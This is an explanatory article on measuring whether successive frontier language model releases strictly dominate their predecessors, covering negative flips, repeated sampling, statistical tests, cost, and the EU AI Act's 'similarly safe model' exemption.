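# Can newer frontier language models do strictly more than older ones? Measuring capability differences between successive releases

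## What would it mean for a newer model to do strictly more than an older one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text to produce text, such as answers, essays, translations and working code. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has built a well-known line of them, from GPT-3 in 2020 to the GPT-6 family in 2026. New models arrive quickly. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 entries for frontier and major open-weight models (models that anyone can download) released between January 2025 and October 2026.

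A newer model does strictly more than an older one if it can do everything the older one can, at least as well, and something else too. This is a stronger standard than a higher average score. Developers usually present a new model as better than the last, and its average scores are usually higher, but whether it does strictly more depends on the two models being compared and on what "can do" means.

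### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, when the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). For a language model, the basic training task is to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and essentially continued whatever text it was given (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*). To get a translation, users did best to type in a pattern for it to continue, such as a few sentences with their translations.

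Next, in post-training, developers train the model further, partly on people's judgements of its replies. This shapes how it follows instructions, reasons through a problem and refuses some requests. The Safety Report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more data.

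A language model's abilities share one set of weights, and nothing in training guarantees that a new model keeps every ability of the old one. Ordinary software is different, because a programmer can add a function to a spreadsheet program and leave the old functions alone.

### Which model is the newer one?

A release is one named model that a developer puts into use, such as GPT-5.5. A generation is a group of releases under one main number, so GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 belong to the same generation. (OpenAI uses the word more narrowly and counts 5.6 as a generation of its own.) OpenAI has also used tiers since June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Sol, Terra and Luna as capability tiers that can each advance at their own pace. Sol was the flagship and Luna the cheapest.

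A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to its strength. OpenAI's *Changelog* records GPT-6 Astra, "our most capable model", on 3 September 2026. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Luna is newer than Astra, but it costs only ten cents per million tokens of input (a token is a word or piece of a word), and nobody would expect it to match Astra on everything. A sensible comparison is between successive flagships or between successive models in the same tier. These two methods can give different results. The successor of GPT-5.6 Sol is GPT-6 Astra when comparing flagships and GPT-6 Sol when comparing within a tier.

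A single name can also cover several models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024. Developers call such fixed versions snapshots. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, they are meant to keep performance and behaviour consistent for customers who build on them. The identifiers of the GPT-5.6 models no longer include a date. Some names are designed to switch from one model to another. OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" in May 2026 to point to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and had redirected it three times by early October.

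Other changes are easier to miss because the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded their understanding of images, and advised customers to repeat their evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems in ChatGPT in January 2026. It cut the "Extended" setting by accident and restored it on 4 February. Someone who tested "GPT-5.2" in December and again in late January was therefore testing two different configurations.

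Afridi and colleagues trace such cases to a general difficulty in separating "the model" from the product around it. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. A claim that one model does more than another therefore needs to specify the release, the date or snapshot, and the settings.

### Dominance

The pass probability of a model on a task is the chance that it gets the task right on one try under fixed settings. Write p_old(t) and p_new(t) for the pass probabilities of the older and the newer model on task t, and T for the set of tasks under consideration. The newer model *dominates* the older one on T if

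p_new(t) ≥ p_old(t) for every task t in T.

The newer model *strictly dominates* the older one if, in addition, p_new(t) > p_old(t) for at least one task. This is exactly what "can do strictly more" means. Economists call the same relation a Pareto improvement when a change helps somebody and harms nobody. The definition uses the true pass probabilities, which we can't observe directly, and estimates from a limited number of tries contain sampling noise.

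Take three tasks and two invented models:

| Task | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.68 | +0.22 |

The average rises by 22 percentage points, and on task 3 the newer model has an ability that the older one lacked. The newer model still does not dominate the older one, because of task 1, and the older model does not dominate the newer one either. Dominance can leave two models unranked, whereas comparing their averages always gives a ranking or a tie.

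The loss on task 1 would be trivial for most users, but the average gives each task a third of the weight, and a particular user may not. Someone who spends 90% of their requests on task 1 and 5% on each of the others gets a success rate of 83.5% from the older model and 82.5% from the newer one. A newer model that dominates does at least as well under every possible weighting of the tasks. Otherwise, the older model does better under some weighting, such as one that puts all the weight on a task where the newer model does worse. A developer therefore needs dominance to promise every user, whatever their mix of work, that the new model will serve them no worse.

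*AI is ready, but are the students?* (Stone, Zhang and Utter, 2026) compares GPT-5's results on a standard 26-question physics test on graphs of motion with earlier published results for GPT-4. GPT-5 was asked each question 60 times in separate conversations. The average score rose by 43 percentage points to 84%, and one question went from 1.6% correct to 100%. But another fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs that served as answer choices. The figures for the two models come from separate studies, so differences in set-up may have contributed, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of that size over 60 tries.

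### Four readings of "can do"

The definition does not specify what counts as a task or the conditions for measuring success. People who say that a newer model "can do more" supply these details in at least four ways, and the same pair of models can meet the definition under one interpretation but not another.

On the item reading, each question in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) counts as a separate task. This is the most literal reading and a very demanding one. Suppose each task independently has a 5% chance of getting worse from one model to the next. The probability that none of 100 tasks gets worse is then 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To raise that probability to 50%, the risk per task would have to fall to about 0.7%. Real tasks are not independent, because a change that hurts performance on one geometry problem will probably hurt it on similar ones. Losses therefore tend to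 occur together, which makes it likelier than the formula suggests that no task gets worse. Still, one should expect dominance to fail over a long list of items, and it is more informative to know how many items got worse, which ones, and by how much.

On the second reading, the "tasks" are whole benchmarks, and p is the average score on each. The three-task example and GPT-5 on the physics test both pass, because gains can offset losses within a benchmark. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found this in a job that companies now give to language models, grading how relevant a passage is to a search query. They counted a regression wherever an older model matched the human grade exactly and a newer one did not, which other researchers call a negative flip. Between versions 3.1 and 3.5 of Google's Gemini Flash Lite, agreement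 with human graders rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one of two test sets. But across both sets, the newer version got 5.7% of the grades that the older version had got right wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, also found such hidden losses between recent GPT releases.

The third reading is about broad skills, such as algebra or reading graphs. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defends it against the item reading by arguing that a single failure may come from an ambiguous question, an unlucky run or a program that misread the answer. On this view, a capability is a stable pattern over a group of similar items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the performance should survive small changes of wording. Both points are reasonable, but the verdict now depends on how one groups the items. If tasks 1 and 2 in the example both test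 arithmetic and task 3 tests proofs, arithmetic rises from 0.70 to 0.875, proofs rise from 0 to 0.30, and the newer model strictly dominates. If task 1 has its own group, the newer model no longer does. Similarly, the lost physics question counts against GPT-5's physics if one groups by subject, but against its visual perception if one groups by the cause of the error.

Under the fourth reading, p(t) is the highest pass probability that any permitted elicitation method achieves on task t. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings or extra training that bring out what a model is able to do. If the newer model fails task 1 only because it adds an unwanted comment to its answer, one more line of instruction may raise its pass probability from 0.85 to 0.95 and restore dominance. But if a few worked examples raise the older model's pass probability on task 2 from 0.50 to 0.95, dominance fails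 there.

Yu and colleagues also have data on this, because they gave each model two sets of grading instructions. One asks for a grade directly, while the other has the model check the passage against a list of questions. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, agreement with the human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under the direct instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under the list. A tester who used only one set would have reported a clear loss or a clear gain, depending on the set. If each model is scored with the instructions that suit it better, the older one stays ahead, 55.8% to 45.1%. This is weak evidence about the best GPT-5 Mini could do, though, because two prompts are few and the direct one reproduces an approach that its designers worked out on an early GPT model. Every verdict on the fourth reading is provisional, because a tester can show that a method works but can rarely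 show that no better one exists.

### Capability and behaviour

The difference between capability (what a model is able to do) and behaviour (what it does by default) separates the fourth reading from the others. Refusals are the clearest example. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks. Such a refusal lowers the model's score on a hacking test but doesn't show whether it has the ability. The gap can also come from prompting. GPT-3 could translate, but the user had to know how to set up the prompt.

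*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. If an ability that an older model showed readily is latent in a newer one, the newer model behaves differently but still has the capability. Users who relied on that ability still lose the use of it, at least until they find the right prompt.

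The boundary between the two is blurry, because almost any score can rise with enough help. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore defines a system's capability as the targets it can reach within a stated amount of work and a stated size of input. It counts hints given during the attempt separately, as assistance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models a budget of ten million tokens per attempt on very hard mathematics problems, instead of the usual one million. Success rose by nearly 12 points on average, so some of the failures at the usual limit had happened only because the model ran out of tokens.

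### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding always

"Can do" also implies reliability, and a model with a pass probability of 0.90 still fails one time in ten. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold near zero, below which a task is practically impossible for a model, and a higher one, above which the model solves it dependably. The choice of the higher threshold can decide whether the newer model does strictly more. In the three-task example, at a threshold of 0.80, the older model can do task 1 and the newer one can do tasks 1 and 2, which is strictly more. At 0.88, the older model can do task 1 and the newer one can do only task 2, so neither does strictly more than the other.

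Scoring models on repeated attempts can widen or narrow the gap between them. OpenAI has used a "4/4 reliability" test, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the pass probability p becomes p^4, and the five-point loss on task 1 grows to 13 points (from 66% to 52%). If one success in four is enough, both models score above 99.9% on task 1 and the loss nearly disappears. Neither rule changes which model is ahead on a single task, since a higher p gives a higher result under both. But the rules do change the size of the gaps, and therefore the averages across tasks.

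The gap between current models can depend heavily on how many runs must succeed for a problem to count as solved. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of 25 engineering problems at least once in three runs, but only 16 in all three. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time, so the two models differ by one problem if a single success is enough and by nine if every run must succeed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent software operations, shows the same effect across the models it tested. Their scores are within seven points of each other when the best of five runs counts, but span 44 points when all five must succeed.

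McFadyen and colleagues measured reach and reliability separately when they compared three successive GPT releases and three of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, from May 2025 to March 2026, with further models in the security tests. They defined reach as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two of five attempts, and reliability as the share of successful attempts on those tasks. Reach increased with newer models on all six benchmarks in the analysis, and reliability increased on five. These trends are for whole benchmarks, so a newer model may still do worse than an older one on individual tasks.

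### Cost and speed

Users may care about price and speed as much as about success. The definition can cover both by requiring that the newer model be no more expensive and no slower, as well as no less successful. A newer model that fails the success requirement still fails under this definition, and one that passes it can now fail by being slower or more expensive. If the two models are equally successful, the newer one can now strictly dominate if it costs less and is no slower. OpenAI made nearly that claim for GPT-5.6 Terra, which it described as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

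Sometimes a newer model is better on the extra dimensions as well as on the scores. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a success rate of 72.6% on a computer-use test and about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of running times, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other cases the newer model is worse on one of the extra dimensions. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.5 is twice that for GPT-5.4, so if price per token counts as a dimension, GPT-5.5 doesn't dominate GPT-5.4, whatever their scores. Price per task would be a fairer measure, since a model may need fewer tokens to finish. In *APIFlow-Bench*, GPT-5.5 came first by 3.6 points, with overlapping margins of error, at roughly 22 times the cost of an open-weight rival.

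Another option is to compare success at a fixed budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend doing this over a wide range of shared budgets, which gives each model a curve instead of a single score. The newer model dominates if its curve is never below the older one's. But it may well lead at large budgets and trail at small ones, in which case which model is better depends on the user's budget.

Prices, unlike pass probabilities, can also change overnight. GPT-5.6 Sol came out at the same price per token as GPT-5.5. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI cut Sol's price by a fifth for input and a third for output, so the newer model went from tying with the older one on price to improving on it.

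## How can one test whether a newer model dominates an older one?

The obvious test is to give both models the same items and count the negative flips, the items that only the older model gets right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how common they are among programs that label pictures. Their motivating case is an update to a photo manager that makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels photos that the old version had right. For N items, the negative flip rate is

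NFR = (number of items that the old model got right and the new model got wrong) / N

A positive flip is a test item that the older model gets wrong and the newer one gets right, and a negative flip is the reverse. The change in the average score equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so a gain of 2 points can come from 2% positive flips and no negative ones, or from 12% positive and 10% negative.

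Yan and colleagues found negative flips in every pair of networks they compared. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of 3%. Even two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures, though both scored 78.3%. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, swapping one copy for the other turns 5.2% of the pictures from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right.

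An image network of this kind always gives the same picture the same label, so each flip is a real change for the user. Flips are much harder to interpret in language models, which usually pick each token partly at random and can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

### Why one answer per item misleads

Suppose an older and a newer model each have a 0.6 probability of passing an item. The chance that the older one answers correctly and the newer one wrongly is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. On 100 such items, one should expect about 24 of these negative flips, even though the newer model is no worse.

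Two runs of the same model can also have similar totals but differ on individual problems. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed mechanics problems in a first run and 8 of the same 18 in a retest, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. It must have gone from right to wrong on four and from wrong to right on three.

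A tester who takes only one answer from each model can also miss a real loss. If the pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a negative flip, in which the older model passes and the newer one fails, appears only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

Averages suffer much less from this noise. For one item, the expected number of negative flips minus positive flips is

p_old(1 − p_new) − p_new(1 − p_old) = p_old − p_new

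so the noise cancels in expectation and shrinks as the number of items grows. Sometimes that is enough to refute dominance, because a model that is at least as good on every item cannot have a lower average. *SpatialWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated physical environments, has such a case. On 609 tasks, GPT-5 solved 52 that the newer GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 solved only 14 that GPT-5 missed. If the two were equally good, each of these 66 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and so lopsided a split would come up less than once in 10,000 times. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.) GPT-5.4 therefore does not dominate GPT-5 on these tasks, at least at the settings used.

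When the average score rises, a test on averages cannot show whether the newer model did worse on individual items. Stone and colleagues found that GPT-5's average gain on their physics questions was highly significant (p < 0.001), even though its score fell sharply on one of them.

### Asking every item many times

The remedy is to ask each model each item many times and compare the shares of correct answers. With K tries per model, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

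√[ p_old(1 − p_old)/K + p_new(1 − p_new)/K ]

If both models have a 0.6 probability of passing a task and each model gets 50 tries, the standard error of the difference between their observed pass rates is about 0.10. An observed gap of up to 0.2 in either direction is therefore compatible with no change. With 10 tries each, the standard error is 0.22, and only gaps above 0.4 can be distinguished from noise.

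*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether changes to AI agents have made them worse, gives a formula for the number of tries needed to detect a loss of size δ:

K ≥ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [ p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new) ] / δ²

Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, β is the risk of missing a real loss, and each z is the matching point on the normal curve. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the first factor is about 6.2. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 on one item takes 47 tries per model, and detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 155. The fall from 0.90 to 0.85 in the previous section's three-task example would take 538. At these error rates, 50 tries per model are enough to detect only losses of about 20 points or more.

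Testers should also run both models close together in time. If they run the old model one week and the new one the next, a temporary fault, such as the one in GPT-6 Sol's understanding of images, can look like a difference between the models.

### From shares to verdicts

Xu and Wu's procedure is a good template. They put 900 items to three recent GPT releases 50 times each and applied Fisher's exact test to each item. Given the total number of correct answers, the test calculates how often chance alone would split them between two models at least as unevenly as observed. If the older model gets 45 of 50 right and the newer one 35 of 50, that probability is about 2.3%. For a single item chosen in advance, most researchers would call that a significant loss.

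With 900 items, though, a 5% threshold could produce up to 45 false alarms, so the threshold must be stricter. Xu and Wu used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no larger than 5% × k/m. It accepts every item up to that position, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted items at or below 5%.

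That standard is sensible for estimating how many items changed, but less suitable for claiming that at least one got worse. If 100 items pass, 90 as gains and 10 as losses, about five of the 100 may be false alarms, and some of those could be among the 10 losses. Holm's correction, which *Calculation and rejection diverge* applied across its 40 tests, limits the risk of even one false alarm. However, the smallest of 900 p-values must then be below 0.05/900 for any item to pass. With 50 tries per model, an item that the older model answered correctly 45 times would count as a loss only if the newer model answered it correctly at most 26 times. A less demanding method is to pick out the suspicious items in a first round and test only those again with fresh answers. With ten candidates left, the strictest threshold is 0.05/10.

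Xu and Wu also required a minimum change of 0.2 in the share of correct answers, and *AgentAssay* requires both significance and a minimum effect. With enough tries, a loss of half a point would become significant, though few users would care. However, the definition of dominance allows no loss at all, so adding a minimum effect means testing for noticeable losses rather than for any loss.

Finally, a permutation check tests the procedure for false alarms. For each item, Xu and Wu pooled the two models' 100 answers, split them at random into two sets of 50, and repeated all the steps. Both sets came from the same mixture, so any apparent change was a false alarm. In at least 95% of 1,000 shuffles, the procedure flagged no item as changed. This check covers only the case in which no item has changed, so it doesn't rule out a few false losses among many real gains.

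### Luck in training

Even before ChatGPT, researchers were asking whether bigger or newer models get worse at some items. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied this with BERT, a family of small language models that researchers adapt to one task at a time. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a single run of BERT-Large was worse than a single run of the smaller BERT-Base on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in the random choices made while adapting them disagreed on 8%, so most of the apparent losses could have been luck.

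To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size: ten from scratch, each adapted to the task five times. They could then calculate how often models of a given size got each instance right. As a baseline they formed two groups that each contained half of the small models and half of the large ones. Differences between these mixed groups can only come from chance. For any threshold t,

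true share of losses ≥ (share of instances that fell by at least t) − (the same share in the baseline)

with both shares taken in expectation. Between BERT-Mini and BERT-Large, 4.22% of instances fell by at least 0.4, against 0.35% in the baseline, so BERT-Large is worse on roughly 4% or more. Across three tasks the lower bound was 1 to 4%, while average accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points.

This method found more worsening than Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which gave a bound of only 1.9% for the same pair. Its task is easier because it estimates how many instances got worse without identifying them. That estimate is enough to refute dominance, but it doesn't show users what to watch out for.

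Some of the losses came from wrong or doubtful labels in the dataset. One of the researchers checked instances that BERT-Mini nearly always got right and BERT-Large nearly always got wrong, along with other instances, without knowing which were which. On the sentence task, the official label was clearly correct for 66% of the first group and 86% of the second. Correcting for this reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. A tester who finds a regression should therefore check the item and its label before attributing the regression to the model.

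Zhong and colleagues averaged over training runs because they wanted to know the effect of model size in general. Someone moving from one GPT release to the next replaces one particular trained model with another. If the new model is worse at something because of bad luck in training, that is still a loss, so only the randomness in its answers counts as noise.

### The reliable change index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, brought repeated sampling to successive versions of modern chat models. The method comes from clinical psychology, where the reliable change index serves to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the error of the questionnaire. Applied to an item, it is

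RCI = (share correct for the new model − share correct for the old model) / S_diff

Cacioli calculated S_diff, a standard error, once for each pair of models, from how well half of the tries predicted the other half. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

The test set had 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question, with 500 each on physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli put each question ten times to two pairs of small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in one pair were separated by a minor update to Meta's Llama, and those in the other by a new generation of Alibaba's Qwen.

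| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Improved, of all 2,000 questions | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Deteriorated, of all 2,000 questions | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Improved, of those left | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| Deteriorated, of those left | 28.4% | 39.0% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 0.50 | 0.90 |

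The exclusions removed questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right. In both pairs, the gains and losses were each much larger than the small net gain. Llama 3.1 lost more questions than it gained in physics, and Qwen 3 did so in law, so by these counts neither newer model dominates its predecessor across all four subjects either.

The Llama results need some caution. The shares for all 2,000 questions imply 426 changed questions, but the shares for the 952 imply 591. The index is also too lenient for questions of middling difficulty, because S_diff averages over many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which show no noise. For Llama, a change of 0.2 counts as reliable, but if both versions have a pass probability of 0.5, their pass rates over ten tries each will differ by at least that much about half the time. The Qwen changes are much harder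 to attribute to chance. Half of them were 0.9 or more, and a drop from ten correct answers to one would happen by luck only about once in 8,000 times.

Cacioli's own permutation check seems to point the other way. Llama's losses exceeded the chance level (270 against 229), while Qwen's did not (254 against 299). But Cacioli shuffled whole blocks of answers, which can show only whether losses outnumber gains. Qwen's chance level of 299 is about the upper limit one would expect if each of its 560 changed questions were labelled a gain or a loss by coin toss. Testing whether the individual losses are real requires shuffling single answers, as Xu and Wu did.

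For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual practice of taking one answer per question with randomness switched off. The index classed 425 questions as changed, but the single answers showed no change on 179 of them (42%). The single answers differed on 329 questions, and the index classed 83 of those (25%) as unchanged. The 42% may be somewhat too high because the index is lenient.

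Cacioli recommends at least three tries per question as an easy improvement. Three tries give a stable ranking of questions by difficulty, but they can't establish that the new model does worse on any particular question. Even if the old model answers correctly all three times and the new one never does, a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time under Fisher's test.

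### What a test can refute and what it can support

If the newer model reliably does worse than the older one on even one item, it does not dominate the older model over any set of tasks that includes that item. No finite test can prove dominance, because the newer model may be worse on an untested task, or worse on a tested one by too little to notice.

Drawing items at random from a larger pool can narrow the first gap. If none of 900 randomly drawn items shows a detectable loss, one can be 95% confident that such losses affect no more than about 0.33% of the pool (roughly 3 divided by the number of items). This bound does not apply to other kinds of tasks, and it covers only losses large enough for the test to detect.

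For the second gap, the tester has to choose a margin and show that the newer model is not worse by more than that margin. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. Even the largest plausible loss must be smaller than the margin. Failing to find a significant loss is not enough, because a test with very few tries would rarely detect one.

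*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares the average performance of GPT-6 and GPT-5.5. On one of its three scores, GPT-6 averaged 1.07 points higher over 118 tasks, with a 95% interval from −2.86 to +4.90 for the difference. This supports the claim that GPT-6 is at most 3 points worse on average on tasks like these, but not the claim that it is at most 2 points worse.

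Testing takes many more answers when the claim covers every item. Suppose that both models have a 0.9 probability of passing each item, and the test must show that the newer model is no worse by more than 5 points. For one item, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 446 tries per model. With 20 independent items at that number of tries, the chance of showing it for all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. An 80% chance of showing it for all 900 items requires roughly 1,900 tries per item and model, or 3.4 million answers. In practice, testers can support "no worse by more than a set margin" for averages, for groups of items, or for a short list of the most important items.

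### Choosing items and settings

An item that both models always pass or always fail cannot show which is better. Such items are common in well-known benchmarks. Before their main study, Xu and Wu asked three GPT releases 30 questions from each of 11 benchmarks, repeating each question ten times. They counted the questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro questions met this condition, compared with 21 of 30 from a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems. A comparison on MMLU-Pro would therefore have shown few changes, whichever of these models was better.

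If a tester chooses harder items, the share of losses will overstate what most users experience, because it then applies to items near the limit of the models' abilities. Items that both models always pass still provide some information, since they rule out a large loss there. A tester who screens out items with extreme pass rates must still keep any item that one model always passes and the other always fails, because it shows the clearest possible change.

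Testers also need to choose the items before seeing the results. If they test the new model only on questions the old one happened to get right, they will find losses even if the two models are identical, because some of those right answers were lucky and the new model won't always repeat them.

The tester must also decide whether to run both models at the same settings or each at its best settings. Xu and Wu changed only the model's name and kept every setting the same. This is what happens when a company switches models and leaves the rest of its software alone, so it is the right choice for finding out what will break. But it can give a misleading picture of capability. In *SpatialWorld*, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 mainly because it tended to declare a task finished too early. It took a median of 11 steps on the tasks it failed, compared with 22 for GPT-5. An instruction to check the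 result before stopping might recover much of the difference, in which case GPT-5.4 still has the ability but has lost the habit of checking its work.

When each model is tested at its best settings, the search for those settings should be equally thorough for both. If a company has spent a year refining its prompts for the old model and an afternoon on the new one, the comparison favours the old model. The tester should also choose the settings on one set of items and compare the models on another, since the best of 20 prompts on a given set will have scored highest partly by luck.

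### A European rule based on such a comparison

Comparisons of this kind now affect what AI companies have to do in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since 2 August 2026. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

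The chapter, whose text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". A provider applies this label one risk at a time, for example to the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which the chapter presumes for a company's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model:

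1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On light-weight but state-of-the-art benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model's scores are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
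3. The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

If a model qualifies for a risk, its provider need not have independent outside experts evaluate it for that risk before release, or give such experts free access for research afterwards. The provider also need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the provider can skip the updated report due to the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It must still assess the risks itself, report to the AI Office before release, and justify its use of the label in that report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

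This rule reverses dominance by requiring that the new model be no better than the old one at anything that matters for the risk. A new flagship will rarely qualify, because its general scores are usually higher. The rule suits cheaper models and small updates.

The conditions meet some of the standards above. They apply to each benchmark separately, so a loss on one cannot mask a gain on another. In comparisons between models, "model" means a single version, which avoids confusing several models that share a name. The chapter also requires thorough elicitation, at least as good as a likely attacker could manage, so a model that merely refuses to answer dangerous questions should not pass as incapable. Its glossary lists large samples, statistical power and repeated runs among the signs of a sound evaluation.

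The weak point is that the chapter gives no figure for a "negligible" or "minor" increase and no minimum number of tries. Some tolerance is necessary, because even an exact copy of the reference model would have only about a 0.1% chance of scoring no higher on all of ten independent benchmarks. The chapter does tell providers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, the highest plausible value of the increase must be negligible, as in a non-inferiority trial, so a provider that tests too little will fail to qualify. The loose reading falls short of that standard because it counts any increase that isn't statistically significant as none, which makes it easier to qualify with a smaller test.

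The design has two other gaps. Scores on whole benchmarks can hide gains on individual items, such as a new ability to carry out one step in making a pathogen, and the third condition covers only differences that the provider knows about. Small increases can also add up, because Appendix 2 doesn't prevent a model that qualified as similarly safe from serving as the reference for the next one. Five successive 2-point increases could each pass as minor but total 10 points.

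How far the comparison can be trusted depends largely on who checks it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that existing requirements give providers considerable discretion in evaluating biological risks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains more broadly that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms the providers partly define themselves. The exemption adds to this problem because it removes outside evaluators when the case for safety rests on the provider's own comparison. There is a reasonable argument for it, since qualified evaluators are scarce and would find little new in a model that really is no more capable than an accepted one. The AI Office can also demand documents and run its own evaluations. It could better judge the claim if providers had to submit the number of tries,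 the intervals and the item-level results along with the scores.

Another exemption in the same chapter has no test. Providers need not apply the chapter's protections against theft to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A model that trails the downloadable one on nine skills but leads on a tenth, such as finding security flaws, would be exempt if "inferior" means having a lower average, but not if it means being dominated.

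## Do scores on different tasks rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which is roughly why many people expect newer models to be better at everything. If a model that trailed another on one skill always trailed it on every other skill, having a lower average would be the same as being dominated.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, measured how strong this tendency is. It ranked language models by their scores on each of 17 benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that the orders are reversed. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as two mathematics tests) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics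 test therefore typically predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Scores on different tasks also tended to rise together in a larger sample of 156 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, which explains correlations by a small number of hidden quantities, to the models' scores on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

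### Old models and new ones in the same sample

These figures combine results from models of very different ages. Epoch AI warns that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two benchmarks that cover a long period. One of its benchmarks has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

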